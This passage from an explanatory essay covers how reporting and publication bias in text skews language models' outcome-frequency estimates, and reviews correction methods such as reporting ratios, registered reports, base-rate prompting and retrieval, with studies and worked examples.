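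The trials should also finish after the model's training ends, so that their results can't be in its training data. The wording of the question matters too. Lee notes that more than 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved, a statistic that many texts repeat. A model could use it to answer correctly when asked whether a drug will be approved, yet still overestimate the chance that a single trial will meet its goal.

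Lee also suggests a way to test whether publication bias causes the errors. For several fields of medicine, researchers could compare the share of positive results in journals with the share in trial registers, then check whether models overestimate success most where the gap is widest. That pattern would be better evidence that the training corpus causes the errors than a general tendency to overestimate, which post-training could also produce.

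*Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) describes a system, based on a language model, that predicted the success of neuroscience trials better than the benchmarks companies often use. But such a system can learn the success rate from the outcomes of past trials, so we can infer little from its accuracy about a chatbot trained on general text.

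The ten scenarios in OptimismBench can't measure a model's error about new businesses, because they are invented. In one, a neighbourhood clothing store is deciding whether to sell online, but there is no real store whose online profits could be checked. A fair test would compare the model's estimates with the share of companies still trading after a few years, using a register of every company founded after the model's training ended.

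### Experts overestimate success too

Human experts make the same kind of error. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists in total predicted the results of experiments. Several of the experiments tested nudges, small changes meant to influence what people choose. These are the average predictions in four of the studies.

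| What the scientists predicted | Average prediction | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra gym visits a week because of a nudge | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| Extra people vaccinated per 100 because of text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Extra people who do what a nudge encourages, in percentage points | 4.98 | 1.61 |
| Chance that a published psychology finding replicates | 54% | 32% |

In the gym, vaccination and nudge studies, predicting no effect every time would have produced a significantly smaller squared error than the scientists' predictions did. In the fifth study, economists predicted how hard people would work at pressing keys for various rewards. They expected a two-week delay in payment to reduce the average score by 71 points, but the score fell by only 25.

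Experience may reduce this overestimation slightly. Scientists who had run more than five trials of nudges overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for those who had run none, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. If real, the difference would fit Lee's argument that senior researchers owe some of their judgement to failures they have seen but never published. A language model can't learn from those failures unless someone writes them down.

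Bowen also suggests a cause unrelated to publication. When asked about a message meant to get people to the gym, an expert thinks about the message and forgets work schedules, the weather and everything else that affects whether people go. A prompt that describes a treatment in detail might have a similar effect on a model.

Astra's forecasts had a smaller error than a prediction of no effect, while the experts' forecasts had a larger one. This doesn't establish that models are now less biased than experts, because the experiments were different. Nudges often have tiny effects, so a prediction of no effect is hard to improve on. Bowen also scored each scientist separately. Averaging many forecasts would have removed some of the random error, but not the shared tendency to overestimate effects. A fair comparison would give experts and models the same plans and measure whether each group's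 forecasts were too high.

The experts' overestimates could also affect models directly, because training text contains forecasts as well as results. People write grant proposals, business plans and launch announcements before they know what will happen, and they often have reason to sound confident. A model may learn its expectations partly from these documents. If so, reporting every failed trial and closed company would correct the record of outcomes but leave the optimistic forecasts in the training text.

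## Ways to correct text-derived outcome estimates

Researchers can correct an outcome estimate that comes from text by inferring what writers left unsaid, measuring the reporting ratio against a complete record, getting more failures and ordinary outcomes recorded, or including a base rate in the question. Gordon and Van Durme thought no single method would fully solve the problem, and every method needs information that is often missing for the outcomes of actions.

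### Inferring what writers expected

Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences that report an exception, which they call disconfirmed expectations, and learning the opposite from them. For example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass often breaks. They also recommend looking for presuppositions, the beliefs a writer takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, which hardly anyone would state outright. Likewise, it would be odd to write "the tree had no branches" unless trees usually had them.

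*Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences* (Gordon and Schubert, 2011) describes a program that searches text for eight grammatical patterns built around phrases such as "but didn't" and "hoping to", then rewrites each match as a general rule. From a sentence about a ship that ran out her big guns but did not fire, it derives the rule that a ship that runs out her guns may fire a shot. Two judges rated 100 rules derived from personal stories on blogs, on a scale from 1 (a plausible and useful general claim) to 5 (a bad one). Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45.

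Some of the bad rules, such as the rule that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid pointless conversations, came from sentences that fitted only one situation. The word "but" can also contrast something good with something bad. "He is very clever but eccentric" doesn't imply that clever men are seldom eccentric, so the program checks a list of positive and negative words before it reverses a rule.

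These methods are even less suited to estimating probabilities. The same pair of clauses rarely occurs twice, so frequencies can't be estimated by counting, and a rule that a glass "may" break is consistent with a 5% or a 95% chance. The writer's expectation can also be wrong. An engineer worried about outages might write that she moved the database "but nothing broke," even if 98% of moves go smoothly. The program would then learn that outages are the normal result.

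Language models could in principle overcome the shortage of repeated sentences. But in 2020, Shwartz and Choi found that adding disconfirmed expectations made most of the models they tested less accurate. The models often failed to account for the word "not".

Sentences that mention a length of time can give a rough estimate of how often something happens. "Bob hasn't slept in two days" is worth writing only if people normally sleep more often than that. In *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (2012), Gordon and Schubert used such sentences to sort everyday activities into categories from hourly to yearly. They also used phrases that state an interval, such as "his daily bread", and references to the last occasion, since nobody who showers every day would say "I took a shower last year". If some people claim not to have slept for days and others for years, the program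 chooses days to allow for exaggeration.

Two judges gave 200 of these estimates average ratings of 2.45 and 2.46 on the same kind of scale, compared with 3.06 and 3.51 for calling every activity daily. The judges also thought that about 30 of 100 activities the program had classified as not regular could be regular.

The method estimates how often people do something, not how often it goes wrong, and it was designed for activities such as going to work rather than rare events. An engineer's remark that a server hasn't failed in three years is a similar clue about an outcome, but a reader can't turn it into a risk per upgrade without knowing how many upgrades took place in that time.

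### Modelling what writers omit

If a newspaper reports that the Denver Broncos beat visiting Kansas City, it doesn't need to add that Kansas City lost or that Denver was the home team. In *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (2011), Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues built a model of such omissions and used it to recover the missing facts.

The model contains rules about the world (if one team won, the other lost) and rules about writing (an article that names the winner tends not to name the loser). Each rule has a weight, and the probability of a possible state of affairs is proportional to

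exp(total weight of the rules it satisfies)

Breaking a rule with a weight of 2 makes a state of affairs about 7.4 times less likely. Because the articles contain only mentions, the program estimates the missing facts using its current weights, adjusts the weights to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps until the weights settle.

Sorower and colleagues compared this model with one that assumes writers omit facts at random. The first row of the table shows the share of recoverable football games that each model reconstructed completely. The other rows show the average probability each model assigned to the fact it was supposed to infer.

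| | Model of what writers omit | Omissions treated as random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Football games reconstructed | 100% | 50% |
| Missing birthplace | 1.000 | 0.565 |
| Missing citizenship | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Missing country of a ship's owner | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Missing country of a ship's flag | 1.000 | 0.519 |

The ships come from 41 news stories about hijackings off Somalia. Sixteen stories gave both the owner's country and the flag's country, and the two differed in 14 of them. An estimate from those 16 stories alone would be that 88% of the ships flew a foreign flag. Under the model's assumption that writers name only one country when both are the same, the share is 14 of 41, or 34%.

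That correction uses no outside record because it takes what a writer leaves out as evidence. But a reporter may also leave out the owner's country because she doesn't know it. Sorower and colleagues don't describe checking the missing countries against a shipping register. The probabilities of 1.000 therefore reflect how strongly the model applies its assumption and don't measure how often that assumption is right.

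The model also makes mistakes when articles leave out too much. In a test with artificial articles, Sorower and colleagues kept two facts about each game and dropped each of the others with 97% probability. The program still reconstructed 41% of the games, but it learned the false rule that the home team always wins. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of related facts, which makes longer chains of events hard to handle.

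A more basic limitation is that the model fills gaps only within articles. In the example of 1,000 database moves, it could infer that the 45 accounts without an outage describe smooth moves, but nothing about the 940 companies that published no account, so its estimate would still be 25% instead of 2%. Sorower and colleagues suggest adding a rule that writers prefer to mention surprising events, but didn't test one.

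### Measuring the reporting ratio

A complete record of even one action makes it possible to calculate that action's reporting ratio. Suppose a company logs all 500 runs of an upgrade and 10 of them fail, while failures appear in 80% of published accounts of the same upgrade. The odds of failure are 4 to 1 in text and 10 to 490 in the log, so the reporting ratio is

4 ÷ (10/490) = 196

The company is also considering a second upgrade, for which it has no log. Of the accounts of this upgrade, 60% report a failure, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the same ratio of 196 applies, the actual odds of failure are 1.5 ÷ 196, or about 0.0077, which means the upgrade fails about 0.8% of the time.

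With only ten failures in the log, the first upgrade's long-run failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. The reporting ratio would then lie between about 105 and 400, and the second upgrade's failure rate between 0.4% and 1.4%. A longer log would narrow these ranges. If failures are very rare, even 500 runs may not include one, and then no ratio can be calculated. An upgrade that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 500 runs.

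The weakest step is applying the first upgrade's reporting ratio to another action. If the second upgrade's true ratio is 50, it fails 2.9% of the time, which is above the range of 0.4% to 1.4%. More data on the first upgrade would not reveal the mistake, however much was collected. A manager who accepts a risk of up to 1% would approve the second upgrade when she should refuse it.

She could test the method if she had complete logs for several upgrades. She would calculate the reporting ratio from all but one, use it to predict the failure rate of the one left out, and compare the prediction with the log. If the ratios ranged only from 150 to 250, that would support using the method on similar upgrades, but a range of 50 to 2,000 would not. Even if the range were narrow, a new upgrade might attract more publicity than any of those with logs.

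Readers of scientific papers can make a similar correction. Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, consider a scientist who knows that journals publish a study only if its estimate is far enough from zero. She can calculate how probable the published estimates would be for each possible true effect, so her conclusion approaches the truth as studies accumulate. A reader who assumes that journals publish every study becomes increasingly certain of the wrong value.

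In the earlier example of a treatment with a true effect of 0.2, the naive reader would settle on 0.50. The informed reader would eventually reach 0.2, but slowly, because a treatment with no effect would have an average published effect of 0.47 under the same rule. It would take a few dozen published studies to distinguish 0.47 from 0.50 reliably.

Heesen and Bright add that a scientist who allows for several possible selection rules can learn from the published effects which one operates. This is compatible with the proof that accounts of failure and success fit any actual frequency of failure, because published effects have sizes and selection changes how those sizes are distributed. Statistical corrections in meta-analyses rely on the same change. A count of failures and successes has no distribution of sizes, so the reporting ratio has to come from another source.

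Few people outside a field know its publication practices well enough to correct for them. Heesen and Bright therefore favour policies such as registering studies in advance, even if scientists could manage without them, because journalists and civil servants also use and pass on the results. A chatbot that summarises papers seems to be in much the same position as a journalist, unless someone tells it how the papers were selected.

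### Recording what usually goes unrecorded

Registering studies before their results are known lets readers see how many were planned, but doesn't guarantee that the results will be published. Suppose a register lists 100 trials, of which 40 were reported as successes, 20 were reported as failures and 40 have no reported results. The success rate among the reported trials is 67%, but the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 40%, if every unreported trial failed, to 80%, if every one succeeded. That range is wide, but readers couldn't calculate it without knowing how many trials went unreported.

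Registered reports go further, because the journal agrees to publish before the results are known. The psychology comparison mentioned earlier, which Lee attributes to Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), covered 152 standard papers and 71 registered reports. Results were positive in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports, so the odds of a positive result were about 30 times as high in the standard papers. If both groups tested equally promising hypotheses, this implies a reporting ratio of about 30, close to the 26 calculated for political science.

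That is a large difference, but some of it may come from the choice of hypotheses, because the researchers chose the format themselves. Someone who wants to retest a doubtful finding has more reason to choose a registered report, since a null result would otherwise be hard to publish.

Publishing more null results wouldn't correct unfair comparisons either. Lee describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. The new method supposedly beat the standard one in 93% of the articles, but 79% of those claims relied on comparison with a weak version of the standard method. Registration would help only if the registered plan specified a fair comparison.

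Lee argues that published failures would also improve language models. He cites a 2025 study by Toniato and colleagues in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data made its predictions more accurate. This is encouraging, but a model can learn to recognise which reactions will fail without learning how often reactions fail. A model trained on equal numbers of successes and failures could become very good at recognising failures and still estimate a failure rate of 50% when the real rate is 90%.

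In a second part of Lee's proposed test on clinical trials, models would first read about related trials that had succeeded, failed, or both. He expects reading only about successes to make predictions worse, though this too is untested. He also wants to separate sound experiments that found no effect from experiments with faulty methods. Otherwise, a model might conclude that a drug doesn't work from a trial that had too few patients.

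For routine work, publishing totals is much easier than publishing every case. In one sentence, a company can report that 10 of its 500 upgrades failed, which gives readers the actual failure rate. But companies may have little reason to publish totals, and one such sentence could have little influence on a model that also learned from hundreds of incident reports.

Most everyday outcomes aren't recorded in any register or log. Gordon and Van Durme suggest asking people to rate how common things are, to capture knowledge that people rarely write down. But people also misjudge frequencies, as the students did when they estimated how common causes of death are. In the image experiments, asking annotators to describe details that captions omit improved the text's coverage, but training a model on more of these examples produced only a small gain. Gordon and Van Durme also suggest using video,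 which could show people blinking and breathing but is less useful for finding out how often database moves fail.

### Putting a base rate into the question

Including the base rate in the question can improve a model's estimate without any change to its training text. On OptimismBench, models usually repeated a stated base rate when given no other information. In most real decisions, they would also have to adjust it for the details of the case.

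Jhang tested this adjustment with problems like the following. A condition affects 1% of cases, and a test detects 90% of them but gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. The chance that a positive result is correct is

0.01 × 0.90 ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 8.3%

When Jhang's prompt broke the calculation into short steps, the models came close to the exact answers, but asking them to weight several candidate answers raised their average error by 2.75 percentage points. The problems were invented, so the results concern arithmetic more than forecasting. Earlier models did worse. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, and other work in which stating base rates as counts, such as 10 in 1,000, reduced this error.

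A correct calculation still gives a wrong estimate if it starts from the wrong base rate. In the earlier example, an engineer's objection raised the chance of an outage from the true base rate of 2% to 5.2%. The same calculation gives 47% if it starts from the text frequency of 25%.

Users often don't know the base rate, so they might ask the model to estimate it first. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this on 100 questions whose answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They gave four models a plain prompt and 37 variations. One variation asked the models to start with the historical frequency of similar events and then consider the details of the case.

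They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. The table shows how some prompts changed the score. An asterisk marks changes that were still significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

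| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think in frequencies | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Start from the historical frequency | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

The simpler analysis did not account for forecasts sharing the same questions and models, so its significant gains are weaker evidence. The gains were also small. For comparison, correcting a forecast from 25% to 2% for an event with a true chance of 2% would improve its expected Brier score by 0.053. In a second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, no combination of prompts robustly improved the score. Asking for both the historical frequency and step-by-step reasoning left it unchanged.

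One possible reason is that a model prompted for a base rate has to derive it from the same skewed text. The questions were also a poor test of reporting bias. For example, one was whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature than a week earlier, and news coverage is unlikely to distort a model's estimate of how often that happens. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

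Prompting the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts worse, even though Bayes' theorem is the right way to combine a base rate with evidence. Forecasts from the Bayesian prompt were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. Perhaps the models adjusted too far for weak evidence, though Schoenegger and colleagues' averages don't establish this.

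### Retrieving statistics before stories

A model that can search for information can look up the base rate instead of recalling it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting models, includes instructions to start from the typical outcome in a relevant class of cases. The stated purpose is to keep a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating the forecast.

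This seems sensible, because what a model retrieves can strongly influence its answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), one forecasting model was right on 86–94% of questions when the news passages in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on only 26–33% when they didn't. Some of this gap may exist because journalists write more about events that are easy to predict. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and made others worse, for instance when a model relied too much on a rumour or on the latest events.

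If a search returns 15 reports of outages and no log, the model may reach about the same estimate as it would have learned from text. Retrieving the log first should help, but nobody seems to have measured how much the order matters. The retrieved statistic also has to be a base rate. "Failures occurred in 80% of reported incidents" is not one, because its denominator excludes nearly every successful upgrade. Even a correct base rate can be for the wrong group. A company without a tested backup underestimates its risk if it uses the 2% outage rate for all companies instead of the 8% rate for companies like itself.

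Reporting bias can also make a good method score badly in a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions generated from news articles over-represent events that happened. On one such dataset, forecasting from a reference class did extremely poorly. To see why, suppose a researcher writes questions about upgrades from incident reports and other accounts, so that 80% of the upgrades in her test failed. A model that gives every upgrade the true 2% chance of failure gets a Brier score of 0.77, while one that gives the text frequency of 80% gets a better score of 0.16.

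Some researchers add slightly altered questions with the opposite answer, but *Pitfalls* describes this as an incomplete fix. Giving every question such a counterpart would make the failure rate in the test 50%, still far from 2%. A fairer test would use questions chosen from a complete list of upgrades before anyone knew which would fail.

### When text frequency is the right target

Correcting text frequencies would make a system less useful for some tasks. Gordon and Van Durme give the examples of parsing and of a program that has to decide which conclusions to draw. If the program is told that John is a person, it could infer with certainty that he has skin cells, but it would be more useful to infer that he probably has a job and lives somewhere. Text frequencies can help it choose because people write about what interests them.

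The same applies to a manager who asks a model to list what could go wrong with an upgrade. Incident reports are a good source for the list because they describe failures in detail, while a log in which 98% of the entries record a success might add very little. She needs the log to decide how much time and money to spend on preventing each failure.
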